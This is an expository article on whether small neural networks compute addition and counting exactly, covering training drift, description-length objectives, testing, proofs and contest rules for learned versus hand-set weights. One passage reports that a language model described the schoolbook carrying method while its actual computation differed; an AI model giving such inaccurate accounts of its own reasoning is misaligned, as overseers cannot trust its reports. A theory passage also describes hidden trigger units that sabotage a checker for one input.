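Counting is about the simplest arithmetic that a recurrent network can do. In the bracket task, the network adds one step for each opening bracket and subtracts one for each closing bracket, and the count should return to zero when the numbers are equal. For a single linear unit, each new value h′ depends on the old value h:

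h′ = Uh + a after an opening bracket, and h′ = Uh + b after a closing one.

El-Naggar and colleagues proved that this unit is exact if and only if U = 1 and b = −a, with a not zero. A few short strings are enough to show that the conditions are necessary:

- The string must end at 0, so Ua + b = 0.
- The strings (()) and() must both end at 0. Subtracting one final value from the other gives U(U − 1)(a − b) = 0, so U is 0, U is 1, or a equals b.
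- If U were 0, b would be 0 as well, and a lone closing bracket would count as balanced.
- If a equalled b, U would have to be −1, and (( would count as balanced.

That leaves U = 1 and b = −a. Conversely, with these weights, h = (n − m)a after n opening and m closing brackets in any order, so h is zero only when n = m.

El-Naggar and colleagues then trained such units from random weights on strings of two, four or eight brackets, with ten runs for each setting. In one version, the network had to say whether there were more opening than closing brackets. In the other, it had to distinguish more, equally many and fewer. These are the average accuracies without trainable constants:

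| Length of training strings | Two classes, training strings | Two classes, 50 brackets | Three classes, training strings | Three classes, 50 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 69.0% | 90% | 51.4% |
| 4 | 100% | 89.3% | 100% | 67.2% |
| 8 | 100% | 92.7% | 100% | 85.7% |

The weights came closer to the two conditions as the training strings got longer, but generally did not meet them. Weights that don't meet the conditions can still classify short strings correctly. With a = 1, b = −1.2 and U = 0.9, for example, the two-class network classifies all four strings of two brackets correctly. It gets ((()) wrong because its count ends at −0.085 although one bracket is still open.

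The two-class loss also favours wrong weights. Balanced strings have the target 0, but an exact counter ends at h = 0, where the sigmoid outputs 0.5. Giving closing brackets slightly more weight than opening ones lowers the loss on those strings. That would explain why the trained two-class networks gave closing brackets more weight on average, while the three-class networks did not.

### Training a perfect counter

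El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, put the question directly by starting some networks at the correct weights. Their counter is a single ReLU unit, for which the conditions are the same except that a must also be positive. After each bracket, the network reports whether any bracket is still open. The training set had 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 brackets, all with correct labels, and training lasted 30 passes through it. A string counts as correct only if the network is right after every bracket:

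| Starting weights and loss | Training strings | 52 to 100 brackets | 1,000 brackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Correct, squared error | 95.2% | 76.1% | 1.2% |
| Correct, cross-entropy | 100% | 95.5% | 2.9% |
| Random, squared error | 91.6% | 62.4% | 0.4% |
| Random, cross-entropy | 97.7% | 83.9% | 8.3% |

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for choosing between classes, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right class. The averages include only runs that converged, meaning that the loss fell substantially below its starting value. Of the runs that started from random weights, 12 of 35 converged with the squared error and 6 of 10 with cross-entropy. All twenty runs that started from the correct weights converged, so each reached a substantially lower loss than the perfect counter had. On the longest strings, these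 networks were hardly better than those that had started from random weights. When training could also change the unit's constant, none of the converged runs that started from correct weights got any string of 1,000 brackets right.

The loss measures how close each output is to its target, not whether the count is correct. For a balanced string, the correct network outputs σ(−0.5) = 0.38. This is below 0.5, so the answer is right, but the target is 0, so the loss is not zero. Only about 5% of the positions in the training strings are balanced. Weights that inflate the count bring the output closer to its target at many of the other 95%, which is probably why such weights have a lower loss. Label noise can't be the reason, because the labels in this task are certain. El-Naggar and colleagues also evaluated a grid of weights around the correct ones and found the lowest loss elsewhere on the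 grid, for both loss functions.

An error too small to notice in training can make a long count wrong. If U is 1.0005 instead of 1, a string of 25 opening and 25 closing brackets ends at a count of 0.32, which still rounds to zero. With 500 of each, the count ends at 161. Validation loss, measured on strings no longer than those in training, is therefore a poor predictor of performance on long strings. In the earlier experiments by El-Naggar and colleagues, validation loss explained only about 9% of the variation in where ReLU counters first failed on strings of 1,000 brackets.

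### Perfect networks for random strings

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with perfect recurrent networks for six tasks, some built by hand and others taken from earlier searches. Each task is to predict the next symbol in strings generated by a set of random rules. A perfect network gives every possible next symbol its true probability. One task is called "arithmetic", but it concerns only the form of expressions such as ((1+1)+1), not their values.

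In one experiment, a genetic algorithm could change only the weights and constants of the perfect network. The table shows the results for two kinds of nested brackets, the task on which Lan and colleagues' search had failed. Losses are in bits. The training loss is the total for the sample, while the test loss covers all strings of up to ten brackets, weighted by probability.

| Objective | Bits needed to describe the network | Training loss | Test loss |
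|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect network at the start | 579 | 2,121.53 | 2.32 |
| Loss plus description length | 490 | 2,121.53 | 2.32 |
| Loss plus absolute weights | 1,202 | 2,064.86 | 2.39 |
| Loss plus squared weights | 1,426 | 2,055.48 | 2.58 |
| Loss alone, with a size limit | 1,731 | 2,031.26 | 2.78 |

With the last three objectives, the search lowered the training loss but raised the test loss. The true test losses are infinite because the networks assigned zero probability to some possible symbols. Abudy and colleagues replaced those zeros with 10⁻¹⁰ to get finite numbers.

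Training can move weights away from correct values because the training sample differs by chance from the true distribution. Suppose a new bracket opens with probability 1/3, but does so 35% of the time in the sample. A network that predicts 35% then has a lower training loss than the perfect one. With enough freedom, a network can fit many of these chance differences, so the perfect weights are not a minimum of the training loss. The usual penalties on weight size don't prevent this because a small weight can still be a very precise number, and its digits can store details of the sample.

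Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from perfect weights on the three tasks where this was possible, and the damage was much smaller. Test loss rose by only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points relative to the best possible value without a penalty, and by 0.2 to 4.2 with penalties. They correctly conclude that none of these objectives preserves the perfect solution, but the experiment used one seed, one learning rate and a strong penalty.

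The small numbers don't show that the networks are exact either. One task uses strings of n a's followed by n b's. Its test set includes strings with more than 1,000 of each letter, but the test loss weights each string by its probability, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ for n = 100. A network could lose the ability to count that far without visibly changing its test loss.

In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, an earlier study of the same task, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) show that a weight penalty can give a correct network a much higher loss than a flawed one. They built an LSTM by hand that is correct for every n, with weights of 127 and 254 to keep its gates saturated. They also trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations, on strings with n up to 21. The best trained network first failed at n = 73, yet it and the hand-built network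 had practically the same average cross-entropy, 0.358. With a penalty of 0.1 times the squared weights, the lowest loss they found near the hand-built network was about 37,200, compared with 42 near the trained one.

This result comes from calculating the loss around each network along two random directions, without retraining the hand-built LSTM. It shows that the penalised losses have lower points nearby, but not how close gradient descent would get to them.

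### Penalising the length of the description

Both studies propose the same alternative, an objective known as minimum description length. It adds up two numbers of bits:

|H| + |D:H|,

where |H| is the length of a code that describes the network and |D:H| is the number of bits needed to encode the data with the network's predictions. The second term is the ordinary cross-entropy. The first makes it worthwhile to fit an accident of the sample only if this saves more bits than it takes to describe the extra precision.

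The code writes each weight as a fraction, with a sign, a numerator and a denominator, and whole numbers with more binary digits take more bits. In an example from Lan and colleagues, the weight 2/5 takes 13 bits. By the same rules, a weight of 1 takes about 7 bits, and 100/101, the value that weight decay produced for the simple adder, takes 31. Weight decay therefore penalizes 100/101 less than the correct weight of 1, while description length penalizes it more.

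The new objective does not always keep a network perfect. When Abudy and colleagues let the search change the architecture as well, it shortened the description of the nested-bracket network from 579 to 327 bits. The total was much lower even though the data took about 9 more bits to encode, but the test loss rose to 2% above the best possible value. With a larger sample, the same mistakes would add more bits, and the smaller network might no longer have the lower total.

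This objective worked better for binary addition. In their 2021 study, Lan and colleagues used it to find a network that they proved correct for whole numbers of any length. The search also reached 100% accuracy on the 62,500 test pairs with only 100 training pairs instead of 400. However, it could use a ready-made rounding-down function, which makes carrying easy to express. To test whether the objective mattered, the researchers repeated the search with other objectives on the task with equal numbers of a's and b's. Minimising cross-entropy alone produced a network with 126 hidden units. Adding either of the usual weight penalties reduced this to six, and minimising description length reduced it to one.

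Gradient descent can't minimise |H| because |H| jumps when a weight changes from one fraction to another. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, built a smooth version for transformers, which is smaller when many weights cluster around a few values. They tried it on parity, which means adding up a string of bits and keeping only the last binary digit of the total.

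A transformer whose weights were compiled from a program needed about 870 bits and was correct on all the longer test strings. Training from random weights with the same objective ended at 2.8 million bits and 60.4% accuracy on those strings, barely better than the 56.4% from ordinary training. Both trained networks were perfect on the training set. The compiled network scored far better on the objective, but gradient descent didn't find a comparable solution. In a simpler test, Shaw and colleagues traced part of the problem to the clusters, which merged into one during training.

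### Sums have certain answers

The results on random strings apply only partly to arithmetic. A set of correct sums has no accidental frequencies for the network to fit. An exact adder that outputs values has a squared error of zero, the lowest possible, on any such set, so it should not show the drift that Abudy and colleagues found without a penalty.

Many networks can fit the addition examples perfectly, and |D:H| is zero for every one that gives the right digits with certainty. Among these, the objective is lowest for the network with the shortest description, which may not be an exact adder if a shorter wrong rule fits the same examples.

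Even when the answers are certain, a penalty can still change the weights, and the damage can be much worse than 1%. Suppose a programmer sets the weights of a 64-bit adder by hand, with separate weights for each column, and then trains it on 20-bit numbers. The inputs for the upper 44 columns are always 0, so the errors provide no information about their weights. This makes c = 0 in the formula w = c/(c + λ), so w is also 0. Weight decay would gradually erase those columns while the adder stayed nearly correct on the training examples. The serial adder avoids this because it uses the same weights for every column.

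Networks that choose between digits also have the problem that El-Naggar and colleagues found, because a correct answer can still have a positive loss. If there are only two digits to choose from and the right one scores higher by z, the cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which shrinks as z grows but never reaches zero. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) point out in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* that gradient descent therefore keeps enlarging the scores of a network that is already right. Multiplying all the scores by the same positive factor doesn't change the answer, because the highest score stays the highest. However, weight decay penalizes the larger weights used to produce larger scores, so training can shift the network towards a different way of producing the answers.

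Varma and colleagues compare two ways a network can fit its training examples, learning a general rule and memorising. The rule needs weights of the same size however many examples there are, while memorising needs larger weights with each new example. Below a critical number of examples, memorising needs smaller weights than the rule. They tested this by further training networks that had reached perfect test accuracy, using a much smaller set of examples. The networks fell back to low test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call "ungrokking".

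This suggests that training on a few correct sums could put a hand-set adder inside a trainable network at greater risk than training on none. Reducing the weight decay might not help much. In Varma and colleagues' theory, the critical number of examples is the same for any weight decay above zero, so weaker decay would only delay the change.

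## Checking that a network is exact

Training can ruin an adder without raising its loss on the training examples, so anyone who needs exact sums has to check the network separately. If the domain is small, a program can try every input. At a billion sums per second, the 4.3 billion pairs of 16-bit numbers take about four seconds. The 10²⁰ pairs of numbers with up to ten digits would take more than 3,000 years at that speed, so a ten-digit adder has to be checked with a sample of inputs or a proof.

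### Random tests

A network that gets a fraction p of all sums wrong will get all n random sums right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). For n = 10,000, this probability drops to 5% when p is about 0.0003. A perfect score on 10,000 random sums therefore puts the error rate below about 0.03% at 95% confidence, which still allows up to about 3 × 10¹⁶ wrong pairs among the 10²⁰.

In general, the limit after n random sums is about 3/n. Bringing it below a single wrong pair would take 3 × 10²⁰ random sums, which is three times the number of pairs, so trying every pair would be quicker.

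The limit also assumes that nobody used the test to choose the network. Papailiopoulos always draws AdderBoard's 10,000 sums with the same published seed, so a contestant can try many networks on them and submit one that passes. If each of 100 networks has an error rate of p, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is at most 100e^(−pn). A perfect score after 100 attempts therefore limits the error rate only to about 0.08%.

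Long carry chains are a bigger problem for random tests. In a ten-digit sum, a carry that crosses at least k columns can start in 10 − k places. With a probability of 0.45 for starting and 0.1 for each crossing, its overall probability is about

(10 − k) × 0.45 × 10⁻ᵏ.

| Columns crossed, at least | Probability in one random sum | Expected number in 10,000 sums | Random sums for a 95% chance of one |
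|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.003 | 32 | 950 |
| 4 | 0.0003 | 2.7 | 11,000 |
| 5 | 0.00002 | 0.2 | 130,000 |
| 7 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 | 22 million |
| 9 | 0.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0000045 | 6.7 billion |

The last row covers sums in which a carry runs through all ten positions. There are 45 billion such sums, but a test of 10,000 random sums has about a 1 in 220,000 chance of containing one.

*Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) sets a stricter standard for small addition networks. A network must be 99.9999% accurate, and researchers must have identified and tested every kind of edge case and understand how the network computes the answer. One edge case is 55555 + 44445, where a carry runs through all five columns. By the formula above, such carries occur in 0.0045% of five-digit sums, so a network that always gets them wrong would fail the accuracy requirement.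 In ten-digit sums, carries through every column are so rare that a network could get them all wrong and still meet the requirement, and only the edge-case tests would reveal the fault.

### Chosen tests

A single well-chosen input can replace billions of random ones. György and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of m-bit numbers, one that checks whether the first is larger and one that checks whether it is at least as large. The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal, so one pair of equal numbers is enough to distinguish them. With random examples, it takes about 2ᵐ, or about 4.3 billion for 32-bit numbers.

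The most obvious test cases for an adder are carry chains. In ten columns, a carry can start in any column and cross any number of the columns after it, which gives 55 combinations of start and length, and it is easy to generate a sum for each. Each chain also needs a near miss, in which the columns add up to 9 but no carry arrives. For example, 5555555555 + 4444444445 is 10000000000, while 5555555555 + 4444444444 is 9999999999.

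In a repeated-digit test, every column contains the same two digits, so either every column starts its own carry or none does, and no carry has to cross a column that adds up to 9. An adder that works column by column could therefore pass every such test and still fail on long carry chains. But repeated digits catch faults that random digits miss, as they did with the Neural GPU.

Tests can also show that training has not finished. Papazov and colleagues tested their controllers every 100,000 training steps. After 500,000 steps, one recurrent network added random 5,000-digit numbers correctly but could handle repeated digits only up to a length of 526. It first passed both tests at 5,000 digits at step 900,000. Another controller got worse before it improved again. Its limit for random numbers fell from at least 5,000 digits at step 200,000 to 1,258 at step 300,000. The final weights therefore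 need their own test, even if an earlier version passed.

A good test set also includes operands of unequal length, such as 9999999999 + 1, in both orders and with and without leading zeros. It should cover every length up to the maximum, because a network that passes at the maximum may still fail on shorter numbers. The boundary values are 0 + 0, the largest possible pair, and the numbers at which the number format begins to round, which depend on the network. For example, the two-layer threshold adder first fails in single precision at 33,554,431 + 0. A tester would find this case by looking at the weights but would be unlikely to find it by chance.

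AdderBoard's ten edge cases include boundary values and the longest carry chains, but a network could fail all ten and still qualify.

### What examples cannot settle

Two well-chosen sums are enough to prove that a single linear unit adds exactly, but they reveal almost nothing about a larger network.

*Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (Back de Luca and Fountoulakis, 2026) studies how quickly the required number of examples grows. The paper calls a set of examples a certificate if only one of the functions that the permitted networks can compute fits all of them. For instance, two threshold units can compute the function that outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1 or if all of them are. With ten inputs, 67 of the 1,024 possible input combinations form a certificate if the network may have at most two threshold units.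 If it may have a third, the certificate has to contain all 1,024.

The third unit can detect one particular input and make the output wrong through a very large weight. The network is still correct on the other 1,023 inputs, so only a test on that one input reveals the error. The construction works for any threshold network with at least two layers. In the simplified transformers that Back de Luca and Fountoulakis analyse, adding one attention head and six numbers per position has the same effect.

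They also apply the idea to addition. The network receives two n-bit numbers and a proposed sum, and must accept the sum only if it is correct. Two threshold units can do this. The first switches on if the proposed sum is too large. The second subtracts the true sum from the proposed one, subtracts a further 2ⁿ⁺¹ if the first unit is on, and accepts if the result is at least 0, which happens only when the proposed sum is correct. A third unit could make the network accept any sum when the first operand is one particular number. There are 2ⁿ such faulty networks, one for each possible first operand, and each example can expose at most one. For 64-bit operands, ruling them all out takes at least 1.8 × 10¹⁹ examples.

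Nobody would expect training to produce exactly these sabotaged networks. To see what it does produce, Back de Luca and Fountoulakis trained transformers with about 205,000 parameters to recognise correct sums. They gave the networks the correct column totals and carries during training, and accepted a network only if it made no errors on two fixed checks. For 10-bit numbers, each check contained 20,000 pairs of operands, with the correct sum and all eleven versions of it that have one wrong bit. They then tested 150 accepted networks of each size on a quarter of all operand pairs, which they had kept out of training:

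| Bits per operand | Networks with errors, out of 150 | Test examples | Median errors of the faulty networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 163,840 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 3,145,728 | 5 |
| 12 | 44 | 58,720,256 | 15.5 |

The ten faulty 10-bit networks had no errors in common. Someone who knew where the errors were could expose all ten networks with ten examples. A random sample needs 3,010,601 examples, or 96% of the test set, to have a 95% chance of exposing all ten. The sample must be this large mainly because at least one network made only a single error, and a 95% chance of finding one particular example requires drawing 95% of the set.

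If the 240,000 correct answers on the second check were independent, they would limit the error rate to about 1 in 80,000, or 39 errors in the test set. The worst 10-bit network made 29 errors, which is within that limit. Faulty networks therefore passed even though the checks worked as well as random tests can.

Targeted sampling partly helped. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis kept only the proposed sums that were correct or had an error in one of the three highest bits. For 10-bit numbers, this third of the test set contained 90% of the distinct errors. For 12-bit numbers it contained only 80%, and one faulty network made no errors in it. The remaining networks may not be exact either, because the test never included proposed sums with two or more wrong bits.

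### No general limit on test length

Someone testing an adder that accepts numbers of any length would like to know the length beyond which no new errors can appear. Papazov and colleagues proved that no general method can calculate such a length for pairs of controllers on an unlimited grid.

No method can determine, for every pair of controllers, an input length up to which testing is enough to show that they agree on all inputs. For any computer program, we can build two controllers that respond to an input of length k by running the program for k steps, with identical visible actions. They end with different actions if the program has stopped by then and with the same action otherwise, so they agree on every input exactly when the program never stops. If a method could supply a sufficient length, comparing the controllers on all inputs up to that length would settle whether the program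 ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can settle this for all programs.

The theorem is about a method that works for every pair of controllers, so it doesn't prevent a proof for one particular adder. It also doesn't apply to every kind of machine. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), a method can calculate a sufficient length for a class of rules if and only if some method can decide whether any two descriptions define the same rule. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) explains how to use such a length. If two programs below a certain size agree on all inputs up to the length for that size, they agree on all inputs.

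Recurrent networks that read one column at a time have a finite memory, so testing them on all inputs up to some length is enough to show that they are exact. If a network with n possible states runs alongside a correct binary adder, which has two states (carry and no carry), there are 2n combinations of states. The shortest input that reveals a difference never reaches the same combination twice, because cutting out the columns in between would give a shorter input that also reveals it. If the two ever differ, some input of at most 2n columns therefore shows it. This limit is usually too large to help with a learned network, since eleven memory values in single precision can have up to 2³⁵², or about 10¹⁰⁶, states.

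### Proof from the weights

If the number of states is small, a program can check all of them without running long sums. It starts with the network's initial state and no carry, tries all four possible pairs of bits, and compares each output bit with the correct one. It then does the same for every new combination of state and carry that turns up, until no new ones appear. A network with 100 states needs at most 800 such checks, and passing them all proves that the network adds binary numbers of any length correctly.

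The hand-set serial adder needs only eight, because its state is the carry. Since only the column total T = a + b + c matters, four rows cover all eight cases. Here s is the sum bit, c′ is the next carry (the second hidden unit's output), and the output unit has weights [1, −1, 1] and a constant of −0.5:

| T | Hidden units | Output unit before the threshold | s | c′ | s + 2c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
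| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

In every row, the last column equals the first. So for each column k,

s_k + 2c_{k+1} = a_k + b_k + c_k.

Induction extends this from one column to numbers of any length. The claim is that after k columns, the bits written so far and the current carry together have the right value:

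Σ_{j<k} 2ʲs_j + 2ᵏc_k = Σ_{j<k} 2ʲ(a_j + b_j).

Before the first column, both sums are empty and the carry is 0, so the claim holds for k = 0. Now suppose it holds for some k. Multiply the equation for column k by 2ᵏ and add it to the claim. The term 2ᵏc_k appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

Σ_{j<k+1} 2ʲs_j + 2ᵏ⁺¹c_{k+1} = Σ_{j<k+1} 2ʲ(a_j + b_j).

This is the claim for k + 1, so the claim holds for every k. At the end, the adder reads an extra column of zeros. The total there is the last carry, which is at most 1, so the adder writes it as the top bit and no carry remains. The written bits therefore equal the sum of the two operands.

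The proof relies on three conditions outside the weights: the carry starts at 0, the lowest column comes first, and the extra column of zeros is present. It also covers any other network whose column step satisfies the same equation. In *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks*, for example, a hand-set network updates a position with a chain of adders that calculate s and c′ from logical operations. To move left, it adds the n-bit number made entirely of 1s, which is 2ⁿ − 1. Dropping the final carry subtracts 2ⁿ, so the result is one less than before. The induction also shows that this fails at position 0, where there is no final carry to drop and the result is 2ⁿ − 1.

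### Adding rounding to the proof

A network proved correct in exact arithmetic may still fail on a real machine because of rounding, as the two-layer threshold adder eventually does. Rounding doesn't affect the serial adder, because all its intermediate results are multiples of 0.5 no larger than 3, which even the 16-bit format bfloat16 stores exactly. The order of the additions therefore doesn't matter either.

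A proof for smooth activations must show that rounding errors are smaller than the margin. In the soft adder with a gain of 10, a missing carry may be at most 0.01, and its worst case in exact arithmetic is 0.0074, which leaves a margin of 0.0026. Rounding in single precision changes the carry by less than 0.00001, so every carry stays in its interval and the induction still holds.

Papazov and colleagues give a similar condition for their learned controllers. Let μ be the smallest lead of the right action's score over any other score when the controller's memory is exactly right. Errors of total size ε in the memory can reduce this lead by at most ε. Rounding can change each of the two scores by up to ρ, which costs another 2ρ. The controller therefore always chooses the right action if

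μ > ε + 2ρ.

The hard part is showing that ε stays small throughout a long calculation. The condition applies to only one way of running the network, because the same matrices can give slightly different results when a program multiplies them in parallel instead of one after another.

### Which checks suit which weights

When weights are set by hand, the proof should come before the tests. The designer knows what each unit is for, so the proof mostly has to explain why the design works and check the rounding. Tests are still useful for finding a wrong sign, a misplaced weight or an unsuitable number format. A few sums will probably reveal such a mistake if all columns share their weights, but columns with their own weights must each be tested separately.

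Ganesan's five-parameter transformer got all 30,000 random sums in its three test sets right, which limits its error rate to about 0.01%, or up to 10¹⁶ wrong pairs. Proving that it adds every pair correctly looks feasible, because each digit it outputs depends on the digit sums of the current and previous columns and the carry into the previous column. That makes 19 × 19 × 2 = 722 cases to check, plus 19 for the units column. The proof would also have to bound the small amount of attention that goes to digits in other columns.

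For threshold networks with a fixed number of columns, engineers can use a method from chip design. They connect the network and a trusted adder to the same inputs and use a solver to search for an input that makes their outputs differ. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the network is exact.

Learned weights come without an explanation of what each unit does, so it makes sense to begin with tests that need little computation. Random sums quickly eliminate bad networks, and carry chains and regular inputs eliminate many of the rest. A proof is then easiest if the designer planned for it before training. If the program rounds the carry and the output bit to 0 or 1 after every column, even a large learned network is equivalent to a table with eight entries, and eight runs plus the induction above prove it exact for any length. Resetting the network's memory at each step also makes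 the number of cases finite. Without such measures, one can extract a finite machine from the network and prove it correct, but must also prove that the network always behaves like that machine.

None of these shortcuts works for a transformer that produces the whole answer from ordinary digit strings. Its attention can combine any digits in the input, so nobody can verify it by checking one column at a time without first working out how it does the calculation.

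## Telling learned from hand-designed computation

Two networks with the same structure, weights and number format give the same output for every input, whether a person set the weights or training produced them. For example, the weights [1, 1] add two numbers either way. Testing the outputs therefore can't show where the weights came from. Inspecting the weights can't prove it either, because anyone can copy a trained network's weights and present them as a design, or calculate weights from a formula and add a little noise to make them look trained.

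Weights were learned, rather than set by hand, if different training examples would have changed them. Checking this requires the training program and the data as well as the finished network.

### How two contests draw the line

AdderBoard has separate leaderboards for trained and hand-coded networks, so it needs a rule for telling them apart. Papailiopoulos counts weights as trained if they were found from data by a generic training algorithm, meaning one that would work with any model and dataset. Gradient descent and evolutionary search both qualify, but a program that outputs the weights of an adder regardless of the examples it receives does not.

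The rule applies only to the algorithm. Contestants may adapt the digit order, tokens, choice of examples and architecture to addition, so a "trained" entry can contain a lot of design. A "hand-coded" entry doesn't have to be written by a person, and several list Codex or another AI tool under "built with". If an AI agent derives the weights from the school method, they are hand-set. The entry is harder to classify if the agent keeps changing constants until the test sums come out right, because it is then in effect searching for weights that fit examples.

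In both categories, the network has to do the addition, not the code around it. Code that pairs up the digits or passes a carry variable from one step to the next breaks this rule. Papailiopoulos suggests checking whether exactly the same code could run a different task if the weights were changed.

Paradigm enforces a similar rule in its contest by running the generation loop itself. It also forbids the function that decodes the output into a number from communicating with the function that encodes the operands. The published checks still seem to leave a gap. The encoder receives both operands as ordinary integers, and the checks require only that it returns at most 35 permitted tokens and gives the same result each time. An encoder that added the operands and wrote the sum into the prompt would pass, and the network would only have to copy the digits. AdderBoard's rules explicitly forbid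 input formats that encode the answer. Swapping in weights meant for subtraction would also expose the trick, because no weights could recover the difference of two numbers from a prompt that contains only their sum.

### Repeating the training

The most direct evidence that training found a set of weights is a program that finds them again. Zarechnev publishes the command and the seed for the 57-parameter adder, so anyone can repeat the run. The seed is far too small to contain the solution. Even if Zarechnev had tried every seed up to 71046, the seed for the 67-parameter version, choosing the best would have supplied only about 16 bits of information, whereas 57 weights in single precision take up 1,824 bits.

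Retraining from other random seeds shows how much the result depends on luck, and it can also reveal weights that somebody fixed in advance. The order of the units in a hidden layer doesn't affect the output, so a layer with 12 units has 12!, or about 479 million, equivalent arrangements. Independent runs will almost never end in the same one. If retraining from new seeds gives a large layer the same weights in the same places, something other than the examples must have determined the order. A single linear unit that adds two numbers is an exception, because [1, 1] is the only solution.

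Running the same training code on another operation shows whether the programmer has to change anything by hand. Curry's Domain Mixed Unit with frozen operand weights fails this test, because someone has to change those weights from [1, 1] to [1, −1] for subtraction. A network that learned all its weights for addition can also fail, because an architecture that lines up the columns for addition may be unable to learn multiplication.

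Changing the training data is more revealing, especially if the new examples consistently follow a different rule. An adder could be trained on sums in base 8, for example, where 7 + 1 is written as 10. Only the weights that depend on the examples should adapt. In Ganesan's design, the angle between neighbouring digits would have to change from 36° to 45°, so if a programmer had frozen it, training would fail unless other weights could compensate.

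Finally, anyone who publishes a trained network can list everything that was fixed before training. The list should include:

- the format of the numbers and the position code
- frozen, tied and starting weights
- any penalties or rules that round or sharpen the weights
- how the training examples were selected.

Zarechnev's write-up comes close to such a list, and it shows how much a small parameter count can leave out. The 57-parameter network represents each token with five numbers, two for the digit and three for its position. The attention weights depend only on the position numbers, and attention passes on only the digit numbers. Before training begins, the design has therefore already separated lining up the columns from adding the digits. The position code is frozen, and so are six more numbers that place the plus sign and the end marker at zero.

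### Solutions that nobody planned

*Reverse Engineering a Neural Network's Clever Solution to Binary Addition* describes a network that learned to add two 8-bit numbers, dropping any final carry, with 422 parameters in three layers. It learned a different method from the one Casey Primozic had expected, which was something like the logic gates of an adder chip. Primozic had also thought the network might need at least eight layers to pass a carry through all eight bits.

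In the first layer, the weights roughly double from one bit to the next, and most are the same for both operands. A unit with these weights turns the bits into a single quantity that rises with the total, much as a digital-to-analogue converter turns bits into a voltage. A wave-shaped activation function then picks out an output bit, which works because each bit repeats regularly as the total rises. The lowest bit goes 0, 1, 0, 1, with a period of 2, the next goes 0, 0, 1, 1, with a period of 4, and the period doubles with each higher bit. A wave with the right period gives the bit directly, without passing carries from column to column. The later layers combine the waves and use tanh to push the results towards −1 and 1.

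The network found this method without instructions, but it used a wave-shaped activation that Primozic had designed earlier to make binary logic as efficient as possible. Much older hand-set adders had also used doubling weights. A surprising solution is therefore good evidence that Primozic did not write it into the network, but it is not good evidence that nobody could have designed it by hand.

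Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, took apart a one-layer transformer that adds five-digit numbers and writes the leading digit first. It trained on about 1.8 million of the 10 billion possible questions, so it could not have memorised the answers. For the thousands digit, its three attention heads find out the following:

- the last digit of the sum of the two thousands digits (ten possibilities)
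- whether the hundreds digits add up to less than 9, exactly 9 or more (three possibilities)
- whether the tens digits add up to at least 10 (two possibilities).

The feed-forward network then only needs a table with 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 entries to get the answer digit. Quirke and Barez inferred this last step without testing it directly, but they did test the heads by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums without carries, the loss rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they did this to the head that handles the digit sum, but only to 0.08 for either of the others.

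This method looks only two columns back. It gets 45 + 55 = 100 right but not 445 + 555 = 1000, where the carry starts three columns before the leading 1. Quirke and Barez's pseudocode for the network would output 0 for the second sum. Such a rule fails on about 1.3% of random five-digit sums. The researchers trained a second network with a different seed, a different optimiser and a slightly different answer format, and it used the same subtasks and had the same weakness.

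Liu planned a network by hand and accepted a similar fault in it on purpose, so such a fault is not a reliable sign of training.

A larger network can learn a more complete method. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) lists what each part of a two-layer adder computes. Before it has read all of the second operand, this network begins to sort columns by whether they produce a carry, stop one or pass one on. It combines these classes from the lowest column up, so the effect of every carry is available before it outputs the leading digit.

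Large language models add in other ways. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, while another finds that its last digit is 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, so a model's own account is no substitute for examining its computation. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that three other language models represent numbers as points on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line, and turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Ganesan's hand-set design also places digits on a circle, so a circular representation doesn't show that a network was learned either.

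Networks trained on the same task can learn different methods. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) studies addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 is 2. Some networks treat the numbers as angles and add them. Others use the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. The method depends on the network's width and the strength of its attention, and it switches abruptly as these change.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. Each group of units favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out one answer. Whether two training runs found the same algorithm can therefore depend on how much detail the comparison includes.

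### When training and a formula agree

Clock-face addition also allows an unusually direct comparison between hand-set and learned weights. In *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023), Gromov wrote a formula for the weights of a two-layer network, then trained the same kind of network from random weights. The task is to find the remainder when n + m is divided by p. With p = 97, 60 + 50 gives 13. The network has one input for each possible value of each operand, N hidden units that square their weighted sums, and one output for each possible answer q.

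In the formula, hidden unit k has these weights:

- cos(2πkn/p + αₖ) for the value n of the first operand
- cos(2πkm/p + βₖ) for the value m of the second
- cos(2πkq/p + γₖ) for the output q.

The phases αₖ and βₖ are random, and γₖ = αₖ + βₖ.

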